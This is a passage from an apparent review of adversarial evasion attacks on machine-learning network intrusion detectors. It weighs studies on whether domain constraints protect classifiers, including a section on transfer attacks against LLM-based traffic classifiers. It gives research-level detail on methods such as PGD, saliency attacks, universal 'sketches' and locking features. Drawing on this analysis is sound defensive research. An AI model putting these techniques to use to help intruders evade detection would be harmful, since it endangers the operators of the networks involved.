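Once the rules exist as clauses, a program can check every adversarial example against them. In November 2021, at the computer-security conference CCS, Sheatsley and colleagues reported that most of the examples they had made with PGD, the standard attack, broke the rules they had learned. They concluded that domains with constraints are naturally more robust than domains without them, such as images. (A year earlier, Sheatsley and colleagues had found constraints "not problematic" for an attacker.)

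### Impossible inputs and the danger they pose

A detector can check each record against the domain constraints and discard any that violates one, because no genuine flow could have produced it. An adversarial example that this check would discard does no harm, even if it fools the classifier. Experiments that count such examples as successful attacks overstate the danger, and a defender who trusts the results may spend money on the wrong problem.

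This follows almost from the definition of a domain constraint, provided that the rules are correct. It doesn't show that the classifier is safe, because an attacker whose record breaks a rule can try to repair the record. The view therefore also depends on valid adversarial examples being much harder to produce than invalid ones.

Sheatsley and colleagues argue that constraints protect a classifier because features depend on one another. Earlier attacks on malware detectors avoided these dependencies by adding bytes to the end of a program or extra permissions to an Android app, which affects nothing else. An attacker who cannot make such isolated changes must alter features that are tied to others. Each change then forces further changes, some of which may make the record look malicious again.

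### Attack, repair and classification

The 2021 experiment favoured the attacker. The attacker knew the model's parameters, and nobody had trained the model to resist attacks. The researchers used the most permissive theory that their version of Valiant's algorithm could learn, and they let the attacker change features that a real attacker could hardly control, such as the number of bytes the server sends back. If constraints protect a classifier even under these conditions, a weaker attacker should do worse.

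The experiment used NSL-KDD and Phishing, with a small neural network for each. Every record in the test set went through these steps:

1. PGD alters the record to get any wrong label. Each round moves every continuous feature by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so 35 rounds can move a feature by up to 0.35. A category either changes completely or stays as it is.
2. During the attack, every feature has to stay within the values observed for the record's own class.
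3. A program checks the altered record against the learned theory.
4. If the record breaks a clause, a solver called DPLL tries to repair it by changing at most 20% of its features.
5. The classifier labels the result. If the record still breaks the theory, the researchers count it as correctly classified.

The class bounds are the rough proxy, described earlier, for whether the attack still works. For a categorical feature, they allow any value seen in the class. The researchers checked the bounds by hand, but each bound covers only one feature, so a record can satisfy all of them and still combine values that no working attack has combined.

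DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, searches for values that satisfy every clause. It assigns one value, works out which other values that forces, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. To limit the search, Sheatsley and colleagues rank the features by how many clauses their current values satisfy, and only the lowest-ranked features can change. A budget of 20% frees two of the ten features for Phishing and two of the eleven for NSL-KDD.

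Suppose an attack has produced a flow with SSH over UDP, and the theory has the two clauses from the previous section, "TCP or {DNS, NTP}" and "UDP or {SSH, DNS}". If only the service is free, it must change to DNS or NTP to satisfy the first clause, and either works because UDP already satisfies the second. If only the protocol is free, it must change to TCP because SSH doesn't satisfy the first clause. If the attack has used its budget on two other features, neither the service nor the protocol can change, and the repair fails. For a continuous feature, DPLL chooses a permitted bin and moves the value to the nearest edge of that bin.

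DPLL searches for a valid record without using the classifier, so it may undo the change that fooled the classifier. A small budget makes this less likely but also leaves more records that DPLL cannot make valid.

### The 82% and the 34%

After more than ten rounds, between 60% and 82% of PGD's examples violated the learned theory on both datasets. Sheatsley and colleagues contrast this with ordinary test records, of which at most 1.7% were rejected.

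After only a few rounds of PGD, DPLL could repair most of the invalid examples, but the classifier then labelled many of them correctly. Longer attacks produced more examples that DPLL couldn't repair, including about 40% of PGD's examples on Phishing. Enforcing the constraints on that dataset restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy, which is the paper's main evidence that constraints protect a classifier.

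That figure depends heavily on the scoring rule, which counts every failed repair as a correct classification. On Phishing, DPLL couldn't repair 40% of examples, which is more than the accuracy restored. The two figures may come from different numbers of rounds, and the classifier would have labelled some of the unrepaired records correctly anyway. Still, failed repairs could account for much of the gain, and possibly all of it.

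A failed repair means only that DPLL found no solution by changing two features, which were chosen without regard to the classifier. An attacker could free a third feature or go back and alter the original record differently. This weakens the case for the rule, which depends on a failed repair leaving the attacker with nothing to send.

The cut from 41 features to 11 also affects the NSL-KDD results. It lowered accuracy from 77% to 70%, so the detector already mislabelled three records in ten before the attack. The remaining features are a connection-status flag, the bytes sent in each direction, two counts or markers of suspicious activity, and six rates. An attacker has fewer features to exploit but also fewer rules to obey, because removing the protocol and service features removed the rules that restrict them. The repair budget, set at 20% of the features, also shrank; with all 41 it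 would have been eight. It is hard to say how well the full detector would have withstood the attack.

### One feature at a time

Sheatsley and colleagues suspected that DPLL failed so often because PGD changes every feature at once, which breaks many clauses. They built another attack, the Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP), which changes one feature per round. It borrows this idea from JSMA, an older attack that looks for the few features with the most influence on the model's output.

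CSP gives each feature *i* a score. Let *J* be the rate at which the output for the attacker's chosen class rises as the feature increases, and let *R* be the sum of the same rates for all other classes. The score is

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } J_i \text{ and } R_i \text{ have the same sign}\\ J_i\,|R_i| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

CSP picks the feature with the largest score in absolute value and moves it by 0.01 in the direction of the score's sign. Take three features with *J* and *R* equal to 0.4 and −0.5, −0.6 and 0.5, and 0.9 and 0.2. Their scores are 0.20, −0.30 and 0. The third feature has the strongest effect on the chosen class but scores zero, because increasing it also helps the other classes. CSP therefore lowers the second feature. (When any wrong label will do, the attack uses the correct class in place of the chosen one and reverses the signs.)

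After ten rounds, at most 10% of CSP's examples broke the theory, compared with nearly 60% of PGD's. DPLL could project almost all of CSP's examples onto the valid set, but it failed on about 40% of PGD's for Phishing. Part of the difference arises because PGD can change an example more in ten rounds. It can move each of ten continuous features by 0.1, while CSP can move one feature by 0.1 or spread that amount over several.

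Sheatsley and colleagues take this to show that an attacker in a constrained domain has to work differently from one who attacks images. It also makes the 82% violation rate a weaker measure of protection, because the attacker can switch to CSP and a filter will then reject few of the examples. The rate was measured for PGD under these rules, so a defender can infer little from it about other attacks.

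### Islands of valid records

In preliminary experiments, Sheatsley and colleagues enforced the domain constraints after every step of the attack instead of only at the end. In some cases the attack could then barely change the input. They describe the valid region around such an input as one of several "archipelagos" and compare the input space of an unconstrained domain to a supercontinent. They infer that the danger in many domains is lower, sometimes much lower, than attacks designed for images suggest.

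Under the protocol and service rule, for example, an attack that changes one feature at a time can't go directly from SSH over TCP to NTP over UDP, because changing either feature first produces an invalid flow. It has to change the service to DNS, then the protocol to UDP, and then the service to NTP. If DNS didn't run over both protocols, the attack couldn't get from one valid flow to the other.

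Bins can also divide the valid inputs into islands. Suppose the theory accepts values of a feature from 0.25 to 0.50 and from 0.75 to 1.00. An attack that moves in steps of 0.01 and must stay valid at every step can't cross the gap, but an attacker who chooses a new value directly can, and so can DPLL. The gaps between islands therefore explain why a gradient attack gets stuck, but adversarial examples may still exist on the other islands.

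### Four kinds of constraint on newer traffic

Later studies tried more attacks and mostly wrote their rules by hand. Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, used UNSW-NB15 and IoT-23, a set of traffic from internet-connected devices recorded in 2018 and 2019. They applied four types of constraint:

| Type | What it requires | Example |
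|---|---|---|
| Mutability | Some features keep their original values | Protocol, service, connection state |
| Value | Each feature has a legal type and stays within the range in the data | A 0/1 column holds 0 or 1 |
| Dependency | Relations between features still hold | Mean gap between packets equals duration ÷ packets |
| Distribution | An altered feature keeps roughly its original mean and spread | Packet sizes stay mostly small if they were small before |

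Only some of these rules are domain constraints. Mutability depends on the attacker. The distribution rule concerns plausibility rather than validity, since a valid flow can have unusually large packets. Some of the dependency rules are linear regressions between features, which describe tendencies that a genuine flow may not follow. Such rules lower an attack's measured success even where an attacker could break them.

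The researchers ran two white-box attacks on a neural network that was 95% accurate on clean data. DeepFool approximates the model's decision boundary with a straight one and looks for the smallest change that crosses it. The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) trades off the size of the change against the model's confidence in the wrong label. As in the 2021 experiment, they applied the constraints only after each attack had altered the record. "Success rate" here means the share of examples the model misclassifies, valid or not.

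On UNSW-NB15, the constraints cut C&W's success rate from 99.30% to 42.20% and DeepFool's to almost zero. On IoT-23, DeepFool's success rate fell from 95.15% to 34.36%. Alhussien and colleagues attribute DeepFool's drop to its use of a linear approximation, which is disrupted when the record is later corrected to satisfy the constraints. DeepFool also stops just past the decision boundary, so even a small correction can push the record back across it.

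After the corrections, 80.88% of DeepFool's examples and 75.85% of C&W's satisfied the rules. If the C&W figure covers the same examples as the 42.20% misclassification rate, between 18% and 42% of them were both valid and misclassified. That is far below 99%, but an intruder who can retry needs only one of them to succeed.

A third attack, ZOO, does not use the model's parameters and estimates the gradient from the model's outputs on queries. It was the weakest attack without constraints, with success rates against a decision tree of only about 20% on UNSW-NB15 and 28% on IoT-23, and the constraints hardly changed these rates. Before any correction, 75.34% of its examples were valid, and afterwards all of them were.

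Alhussien and colleagues also tested whether examples made for one model fool another, as they must when the attacker can't inspect the real detector. Between two neural networks with the same layers, C&W's examples transferred about as well with constraints as without. DeepFool's unconstrained examples fooled the second network 99.80% of the time, but its constrained ones had already failed on the first. Constraints made little difference when the second model had a different architecture, because few examples from any of the attacks fooled it even without them.

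Alhussien and colleagues also built their constraints into JSMA and compared the results with those that Sheatsley's group had published in 2022 for the same dataset. The attack succeeded less often under the newer rules, which they take as a sign of greater robustness. But a longer list of rules tends to lower the success rate whether or not a real attacker has to obey them.

### Invalid examples in the IoT study

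*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 80.3% of adversarial examples were invalid. The paper is presented as a study of the Internet of Things, but it uses NSL-KDD data, recorded long before such devices were common. Its attacks start only from malicious records, which is closer to what an intruder needs than the mix of benign and malicious records used in 2021.

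The 80.3% doesn't confirm the earlier 82%, because the two figures measure different violations. Grini and colleagues' filter checks that 0/1 columns hold 0 or 1, that a record has exactly one protocol, and that its service and flag are ones that TCP permits. It doesn't check arithmetic between continuous features. The 2021 attack kept categories whole, so category errors couldn't add to the violation rate.

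Some of the 80.3% may come from the filter itself. The text describes rounding the 0/1 columns, but the published pseudocode converts them to integers, which in many programming languages drops the decimals. A TCP column lowered from 1 to 0.99 would then become 0 instead of 1. The filter also returns only TCP records, so it would discard any unaltered UDP record it received.

Grini and colleagues find that JSMA is the most practical attack, because it changes few features, and that C&W produces the fewest invalid examples. They consider PGD and its relatives poorly suited to network data because they modify every feature. This agrees with the 2021 comparison between PGD and CSP.

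They also made examples on one neural network, tried them on other classifiers, and measured *severity*, meaning how much damage an attack does. These are some of the values before and after filtering:

| Classifier | JSMA | C&W | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 36.32 → 25.55 | 35.84 → 25.55 | 53.80 → 1.70 |
| Random forest | 41.61 → 4.27 | 39.20 → 31.39 | 48.03 → 4.27 |
| Nearest neighbours | 35.39 → 44.13 | 35.29 → 25.75 | 38.42 → 0.85 |
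| Convolutional network | 23.83 → 9.98 | 8.53 → 1.92 | 54.38 → 0.16 |

PGD becomes almost harmless against all four classifiers, while C&W keeps most of its effect on the first three. The rise for JSMA against nearest neighbours suggests that severity is a share of the examples that survive the filter, since discarding examples can't increase the number of successes. None of these attacks took the rules into account, so the remaining successes in the table passed the filter by accident, and an attack designed to satisfy the filter could do better.

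### Many violations, little change in detection

A high violation rate does not necessarily mean much protection. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) altered malicious flows from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used intrusion dataset. The attacks could change only 42 features that an attacker plausibly controls, such as the sizes and timing of outgoing packets, and typically by no more than a factor of about two. After each attack, Zaro's program rounded whole-number features and put every minimum, mean and maximum in the right order.

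Even so, 74% to 93% of the altered flows (including those made by blending two attacks) broke at least one of eight formulas that relate features to one another, although every clean test flow satisfied all eight. Zaro then recomputed the dependent features so that the formulas held, and measured detection again with the alarm threshold set for about 1% false alarms on benign traffic.

Under the strongest attack tried, a random forest detected 99.8% of the malicious flows both before and after the correction, which left almost no room for improvement. A convolutional network's detection rate rose from 90.9% to 94.3%, a modest gain in the direction that Sheatsley and colleagues would predict. A transformer's rate fell from 94.6% to 93.2%, so correcting the impossible flows made them slightly harder for it to detect.

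## The case that constraints leave enough room for attack

Zaro's corrections changed detection only modestly, as one would expect if classifiers get many rule-obeying records wrong. Sheatsley and colleagues started from the opposite hypothesis but came to this view in their 2020 paper, and kept it in the journal version, *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues, 2022).

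A classifier learns from genuine records, which cover only a small part of what the rules allow. A TCP flow can use any of dozens of services, with many different byte counts, error rates and login attempts, but the training data contain only the combinations that occurred. The rules exclude impossible combinations but allow unusual ones, for which the training data don't determine the classifier's output. An attacker needs only one of these that the classifier labels benign. On this view, the high violation rates that the same group published in 2021 mean that PGD searches in the wrong place, and a better search could still find valid examples.

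### A saliency attack that repairs as it goes

Sheatsley and colleagues adapted JSMA, an older attack that changes a few influential features. The original either only raises features or only lowers them, depending on a setting, whereas their Adaptive JSMA chooses a direction for each feature. Like the later CSP, it skips features that would move the scores for "benign" and the other classes in the same direction. The attack ends when the classifier labels the input benign or when the number of changed features reaches a limit.

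That limit doesn't cap how far each feature moves, so a change to only four features can be drastic. Sheatsley and colleagues argue that such a limit suits networks, where an attacker controls certain features and has no human viewer to deceive.

After each change, the attack checks the record against the learned constraints of the form "if the protocol is TCP, then ...". In the paper's example, the attack starts from a UDP flow that uses TFTP, a simple file-transfer service, and the saliency scores favour switching to FTP, another file-transfer service.

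1. The attack changes the service to FTP.
2. It looks up which protocols the training data pair with FTP and finds only TCP.
3. It switches the protocol from UDP to TCP.
4. From then on, it considers only features that TCP flows can have, and it leaves the new service alone.
5. It sets every feature that TCP flows can't have to zero.

If a service runs over several protocols, the attack keeps the current one where it can and otherwise picks the permitted protocol with the highest saliency score. The researchers include all these extra changes when they measure how much a record has changed.

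The switch to TCP also gives the attacker more inputs to use. Under the constraints learned from NSL-KDD, TCP flows can use 112 of the classifier's 123 inputs, while UDP flows can use 27 and ICMP flows 29. The search also continues after each repair, so it can recover progress toward misclassification that the repair undid. The DPLL repair of 2021, in contrast, was applied at the end and did not take the classifier into account.

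The constraints are loose, though. Sheatsley and colleagues point out that some NSL-KDD features are inverses of one another, such as the shares of recent connections that went to the same service and to different ones. Their constraints can't express this relation, so the attack can raise one share without lowering the other. Some records counted as feasible in this experiment may therefore be impossible, which would inflate the success rate by an unknown amount.

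### Success on records the detector had caught

The researchers trained five networks on each of four datasets, giving each network a different fifth of the training data. Besides NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, they used two image datasets without domain constraints, MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The attack succeeded against the network it was built for in 99% to 100% of attempts on NSL-KDD records, all attempts on UNSW-NB15 records, and 94% to 100% of attempts on images.

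One of the NSL-KDD detectors behind these figures labelled 2,532 of the 6,416 malicious records in its half of the test set (39%) as benign before anyone attacked it. The researchers attacked the other 3,884 and got nearly all of them labelled benign, changing about four of the 123 inputs on average. (The journal version gives a success rate of 3.99% for one rare class, which looks like a misprint for "3: 99%", since the preprint numbers its classes.) A detector that misses two attacks in five has learned a poor boundary, and it is hard to say how well the attack would work against a better one.

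### One change for every record

Nearly all the adversarial examples for NSL-KDD changed the service to IRC, a chat protocol, and increased the feature `num_access_files`, a count taken from packet contents. Sheatsley and colleagues found the reason in the data, where records with these values are overwhelmingly benign.

This suggested that an attacker could work out one change in advance and apply it to every record, a *universal perturbation*. The researchers first tried every perturbation from the saliency attack on every test record, and a handful worked almost everywhere. Most of the features in that handful were also the ones the attack changed most often overall. So the researchers counted how often the attack had raised or lowered each feature, including changes made to satisfy the constraints, and took the *n* most frequent changes, which they call an *adversarial sketch*. The counts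 stayed much the same when they reshuffled the training data or used different training settings.

A sketch gets its constraints from the examples whose changes were counted to build it. But it combines changes from many records, and the published method does not separately check each record after a sketch has altered it. The claim that sketches obey the constraints is therefore weaker than the same claim for the saliency attack.

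The researchers built sketches from one half of the test set and applied them to the other. They also measured *transfer*, meaning how often an example that fooled one network also fooled another of the same design.

| | NSL-KDD | UNSW-NB15 | MNIST | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency attack, original network | 99–100% | 100% | 99–100% | 94–99% |
| Saliency attack, other networks | 51–93% | 50–97% | 2–53% | 0.5–3% |
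| Sketch, original network | 100% | 88–100% | 24–42% | 27–44% |
| Sketch, other networks | 100% | 77–100% | 9–54% | 2–29% |

On the two network datasets, transfer rates averaged 73% for the saliency attack and 97% for sketches. An attacker who can't inspect the real detector could train a substitute on similar data, compute one sketch and reuse it. Some of the records counted as transfers may be ones the second network would have missed anyway. Sketches worked less well against other kinds of classifier. On NSL-KDD they fooled support vector machines 82% to 93% of the time but decision trees only 16% to 50%.

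Sometimes changing three features made a classifier mislabel more than 80% of the test inputs. Sheatsley and colleagues attribute this partly to skewed features like the two above. If almost every IRC record in the training data is benign, a classifier can treat IRC as a sign that a flow is benign, and the constraints let an attacker mark any TCP flow as IRC. They think images are less vulnerable to such shortcuts because they have many more features, with values spread more evenly across the classes.

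This is the best evidence for the view, since the constrained data was easier to attack than images, at least by transfer and by sketch. But the two cases differ in more than their constraints. Flows have far fewer features than images, and the network detectors were 75% to 77% accurate, while the digit classifier was 98% accurate. Isolating the effect of the constraints would require attacking the same detector with and without them. The results show that these constraints didn't protect these detectors, but the constraints may still have made the attacks harder, and Sheatsley and colleagues still expect constraints to help in other domains, such as malware.

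In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020), Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian applied other search methods, including a genetic algorithm, to the same two datasets. They report high misclassification rates for eleven kinds of classifier, so the weakness isn't limited to one attack.

### Locking features at random

Making a web attack look like chat traffic satisfies the learned rules, but the altered traffic may not work well as an attack. Sheatsley and colleagues accept that an altered flow must still achieve the attacker's goal, but they found this hard to test, because whether a flood overwhelms a server depends on the server, and the value of what a scan finds is difficult to measure. They therefore locked randomly chosen features instead of trying to decide which ones an attack needs.

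They trained a new detector on all of the NSL-KDD training data and chose 317 records that it classified correctly and with the most confidence. Then they locked between 1 and 41 of the 41 original features, trying up to 1,500 random sets of each size, and ran the saliency attack on the features that remained free. In total, they tested 55,723 sets in 17.7 million attempts. The success rate began to fall only when about 12 features remained free. With five free features, it was still slightly under 50%.

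The five-feature result doesn't establish Sheatsley and colleagues' conclusion that the weakness extends beyond a handful of features. Suppose that only five of the 41 features could fool the detector, and that changing any one of them was enough. Of the 749,398 ways to choose five free features, 49.7% include at least one of those five, so the attack would succeed about half the time, as it did. With 12 free features, the same assumption gives 84%, which also fits a success rate that has begun to fall. The real detector may well have more weak points, but an average over random sets of features can't rule out that it has only a few.

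The difference matters because an attack doesn't lock features at random. An intruder exploiting a flaw in a web server has to keep the service feature unchanged, and that is the feature the saliency attack changes most often. If the features an attack needs in order to work are also the ones that reveal it, locking them could protect the detector far better than locking the same number of features at random.

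Lin, Shi and Xue (2018), in *IDSGAN*, had already tried locking the features an attack needs to function. They trained a neural network to alter NSL-KDD records, guided by a second network that imitated the detector. For denial-of-service attacks, they locked the basic features of the connection and the statistics on traffic in the past two seconds. The network could change only features taken from packet contents and statistics over the last 100 connections. Seven kinds of detector caught between 73% and 85% of the original attacks, but each caught less than 2% of the altered ones.

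Lin and colleagues then locked 12 more features at random, about half of those still free. The detection rate for nearest neighbours recovered to 71%, close to its original 77%, while the rate for naive Bayes was still below 1%. The protection from locking features evidently depends on the classifier as well as on the number of features locked.

Their division of features by function is also coarse. A flood that leaves thousands of half-open connections raises both the error rate over the past two seconds and the error rate over the last 100 connections. During a heavy flood, those 100 connections mostly fall within the two seconds, so the two rates should nearly agree. An attack that holds one rate fixed and lowers the other creates a record that no such flood would produce. The experiment supports the view that function-based locking leaves plenty of room for attack only if one ignores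 how the locked and free features depend on each other.

Sheatsley and colleagues concede in the journal version that turning a successful vector into packets by hand is intractable. They suggest that an attacker could use a commercial traffic generator such as PerfectStorm, which produced the malicious flows in UNSW-NB15 and accepts constraints on the traffic it creates. They didn't test this suggestion.

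### Attacks on language-model classifiers

The detectors of 2020 were small networks that read numbers. Some newer ones write each flow out as text and ask a large language model (LLM) to classify it. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, attacked seven such models while changing only features that the sender controls. The study sorts features into three groups:

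| Group | What determines the value | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Directly controllable | The sender alone | Bytes and packets sent, TCP flags |
| Indirectly controllable | The sender's behaviour over time | Connection rates, gaps between packets in both directions |
| Uncontrollable | The other machine, the network or the monitor | Bytes returned, round-trip time |

The attack can change each directly controllable feature by up to a fraction ε of its range, but it cannot change features in the other two groups. This restriction is sometimes stricter than reality, since a client can lengthen its round-trip time by delaying an ACK. Timing features can be classed as directly controllable or not. A companion paper, *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026), classes gaps between the sender's own packets as directly controllable because the sender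 schedules them.

Li's attacker builds adversarial examples without querying the target LLM. The attacker trains a substitute, an ensemble of decision trees, on public data, finds examples that fool it and sends them to the LLM. The table gives average success rates for a version of PGD that estimates gradients, with ε between 0.01 and 0.50. LightGBM, another ensemble of decision trees, is included for comparison. An attack counts as successful if the classifier was right about the original record and wrong about the altered one, even if the altered record breaks the domain's rules.

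| Dataset | Controllable features | LLMs, all records | LLMs, malicious records | LightGBM, all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 20 of 41 | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 15 of 41 | 29% | 41% | 33% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | 69% | 78% | 48% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 54% | 64% | 8% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 31% | 57% | 44% |

An attacker who controls a third of the features and has never seen the detector can still get many malicious flows misclassified. Changing one feature at a time worked much worse against LLMs, with an average success rate of 0.5% on RT-IoT2022. The sparse changes that worked against a tree ensemble in the 2020 saliency attack don't seem to work against a language model.

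Some of the LLMs were poor classifiers even before the records were altered. Li kept any model with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, averaged over classes) of at least 0.45, and none exceeded 0.68 on NSL-KDD. But one model that scored 0.99 on HIKARI-2021 still failed on 46% of the altered records.

Much of the attack's success did not depend on guided search. On RT-IoT2022, random changes of the same size to the same features fooled one LLM 45% of the time, compared with 61% for the guided attack. On HIKARI-2021 the figures were 9% and 13%, which are hard to reconcile with the 46% reported for the same model in the main results. Li's companion paper also finds that LLM classifiers trained on clean flows are unstable when random noise alters their inputs. An attacker benefits from this instability as much as from any other weakness, but it is a flaw in the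 classifier that better training could reduce, regardless of what the constraints allow.

Li states that the attack doesn't enforce data types or relations between features, or check that the altered flow still does harm. The reported "constraint violation rate" of 0% means only that no frozen feature changed, so it isn't comparable with the violation rates in earlier sections. Li did test the effect of data types on NSL-KDD, where rounding packet counts and similar features to whole numbers lowered success by 3.6% at ε = 0.05 and by 22% to 26% at 0.15 and above.

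Relations between features are a bigger problem, because changing some features while freezing others can violate those relations. In UNSW-NB15, for example, Li lets the attack change the number of packets sent but freezes the packet rate. With more packets at the same rate, the flow has to last longer, but nothing in the attack makes the duration match. The companion paper acknowledges that an attacker limited to feasible traffic couldn't make all the changes that independent perturbation allows. The study therefore tests a constraint on the adversary, namely which features the sender can control, and leaves the domain constraints largely untested. Li also didn't replay any altered flows on a network, so nobody knows how many of the successful ones would still have worked as attacks.

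## The case that only real packets and files count

The experiments in the last two sections altered rows of a table, and most left open whether the altered traffic would still work as an attack. A third group of researchers thinks such experiments can't establish a threat, whatever rules the rows obey. They see a feature vector as a proxy for the traffic or file behind it, and they count an attack only when real traffic or a real file gets past the model and still does its job.

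Simidžioski (2021), in a Delft thesis, says that attackers cannot apply feature-space techniques in practice. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS*, a 2024 paper on intrusion detectors, gives two reasons: attackers rarely have access to the feature vectors, and network rules and correlations between features complicate any change. If this is right, operators can learn little about intruders from the 82% violation rate and the 99% success rate in the earlier sections, because both describe feature vectors.

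### Four conditions on a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues gave this view its usual framework, which *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises as four families of constraints. Suppose the invented flow record (ten packets, 6,000 bytes, two seconds) comes from an attacker who sends an exploit to a web server. The four families then look like this:

| Constraint | In the web attack |
|---|---|
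| Available transformations | The attacker can add a packet or wait before sending one, but can't edit the server's replies |
| Preserved semantics | The exploit still arrives intact and the server still acts on it |
| Plausibility | An analyst who looked at the traffic would not find it odd |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The change survives whatever happens before feature extraction, such as a gateway that drops malformed packets |

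The first two are the adversary's constraints, one on reach and one on the goal. Domain constraints don't need a separate row because real packets satisfy them anyway. The extractor computes the mean from the same packets it counts, so the mean can't contradict the byte count except through the tool's rounding. An attacker who works with packets therefore automatically gets the consistency that a feature-space attack has to enforce.

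What the attacker loses is the gradient. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), a survey, describes the attack as a search for a cheap change to the real object *z*. With φ for the feature mapping and *f* for the classifier, the attacker looks for the altered object *z*′ that solves

$$\min_{z'}\ \mathrm{cost}(z, z') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\phi(z')) \neq f(\phi(z)).$$

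Pierazzi and colleagues' conditions restrict which *z*′ the attacker may consider. According to the survey, φ is "usually neither invertible nor differentiable". The first section explained why it has no simple inverse. It isn't differentiable because real objects change in whole steps. A flow has ten packets or eleven, and a program either contains an instruction or doesn't. The attacker can use the gradient to find which features to move, but not to work out which packets to send.

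*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) uses a flow's duration to illustrate the difference. In feature space the attacker raises a number, while in problem space the attacker has to change the malware so that it communicates more slowly, and then check which feature values the extractor computes from the traffic. Many packet-level attacks begin with a vector that fools the model and then search for packets to match it. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* points out that the best traffic the attacker can send may not be close to that vector.

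### One extra packet

Suppose the gradient points towards a smaller mean packet size, so the attacker adds one 100-byte packet to the invented flow. The result depends on when the attacker sends it.

| Feature | Original | Extra packet within the two seconds | Extra packet 0.2 s after the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Bytes | 6,000 | 6,100 | 6,100 |
| Mean packet size | 600 bytes | 554.5 bytes | 554.5 bytes |
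| Duration | 2 s | 2 s | 2.2 s |
| Packet rate | 5 per second | 5.5 per second | 5 per second |

The attacker wanted to move only the mean. The packet and byte counts moved too, along with either the rate or the duration. If the extractor also stores the smallest packet size and the spread of sizes, those will probably change as well. These are the side-effect features that the first section mentioned. Write δ for the change that the attacker wants and η for the side effects, and the detector receives

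$$\phi(z') = \phi(z) + \delta + \eta.$$

The attacker chooses *z*′ and has to accept the η that comes with it. Suppose a detector's suspicion score falls by 0.10 because of the smaller mean but rises by 0.15 because of the extra half packet per second. If nothing else affects the score, adding the packet raises it by 0.05, even though the smaller mean alone would have lowered it. Sending the packet later avoids the higher packet rate but makes the flow last longer, and the detector may respond to that too.

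Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, use a similar example of one packet added to a flow of ten. They sort features into three groups much like Li's, and they also treat the packets and bytes that come back as outside the attacker's control. But an attacker can still affect these indirectly. A server acknowledges the data it receives, so an extra packet containing data can trigger an extra reply.

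### A consistent record of an attack that can't work

Consistency between features does not make an attack work. Take a record with these values:

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Protocol | TCP |
| Packets | 10 |
| Bytes | 400 |
| Duration | 2 s |
| Mean packet size | 40 bytes |
| Packet rate | 5 per second |
| SYN to SYN-ACK | 0.03 s |
| SYN-ACK to ACK | 0.02 s |
| Round-trip time | 0.05 s |

A flow record of ten TCP packets and 400 bytes satisfies all seven rules given for the invented flow in the section on writing constraints down. But a TCP packet sent over IPv4 needs at least 40 bytes of headers, so if the byte count starts at the IP header, all 400 bytes are headers and the packets carry no content. A client can send such packets, so the record is realisable, but the flow can't deliver an exploit.

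A less extreme record can fail in the same way. If the exploit needs 5,000 bytes of content, a flow of ten packets totalling 5,000 bytes is too small, because headers take up at least 400 of those bytes. Its mean packet size of 500 bytes looks normal, and no rule in the list forbids it.

A researcher who knew this exploit could remove these two records by adding a minimum byte count to the rules, but no list of rules on the vector is enough to show that an attack works. An attacker could send 5,600 bytes of exploit or 5,600 bytes of random text in packets of the same sizes at the same times. If the server responds in the same way, both flows produce the same record, though only the first is an attack. I think this is the strongest argument for the view, because it would hold even with a perfect set of domain constraints.

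### Vectors that look realistic

Researchers often describe altered vectors as realistic traffic. Zolbayar (*Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN*, 2022) trained a generative network to produce flows that obey domain constraints and evade two neural detectors. Success rates averaged 99% for an attacker who knew the detection model, 85% for one who didn't, and 70% in a more restricted version of the second case. Zolbayar calls the flows "highly realistic", but they are realistic only in that their features obey the constraints, so the web-attack problem above still applies.

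*NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) also works on flow records. It first looks for features that an attack can change without disturbing the rest. It groups features by how strongly they correlate and treats those outside the groups as free to change, which gives 16 of 39 features on UNSW-NB15 and 30 of 77 on CIC-IDS2017. A diffusion model, trained to turn noise into data step by step, then generates a record, and at each step the attack nudges the free features toward a wrong label.

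Weak correlation is a poor test of independence, because a strict rule can still connect two weakly correlated features. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest packet size influences the mean, but they treat it as free to vary because the two correlate only weakly. Yet a flow whose smallest outgoing packet has 700 bytes can't have a mean outgoing packet size of 600 bytes.

On UNSW-NB15, a small neural network was 89.12% accurate on clean data. The one-step gradient attack lowered its accuracy to 16.43%, and NetDiffuser's version of the same attack lowered it only to 65.71%. After a filter removed the inputs it flagged as adversarial, NetDiffuser's version was the more effective of the two, with accuracy at 46.84% compared with 62.23% under the plain attack. The paper's headline gain of up to 29.93% is a difference in percentage points between success rates after such filtering.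 The gain shows that NetDiffuser's records are harder to filter out, which is a matter of plausibility.

Kumar and colleagues judged realism by statistical distance from the original data and by looking through a sample of records. They did not build packets, replay traffic or test whether an attack still worked. It is also unclear whether the finished record still describes the original attack. By their account, the method first turns the original flow into random noise. If little of the flow survives that step, a record that the detector labels benign may in fact describe a benign flow.

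### Packets on paper

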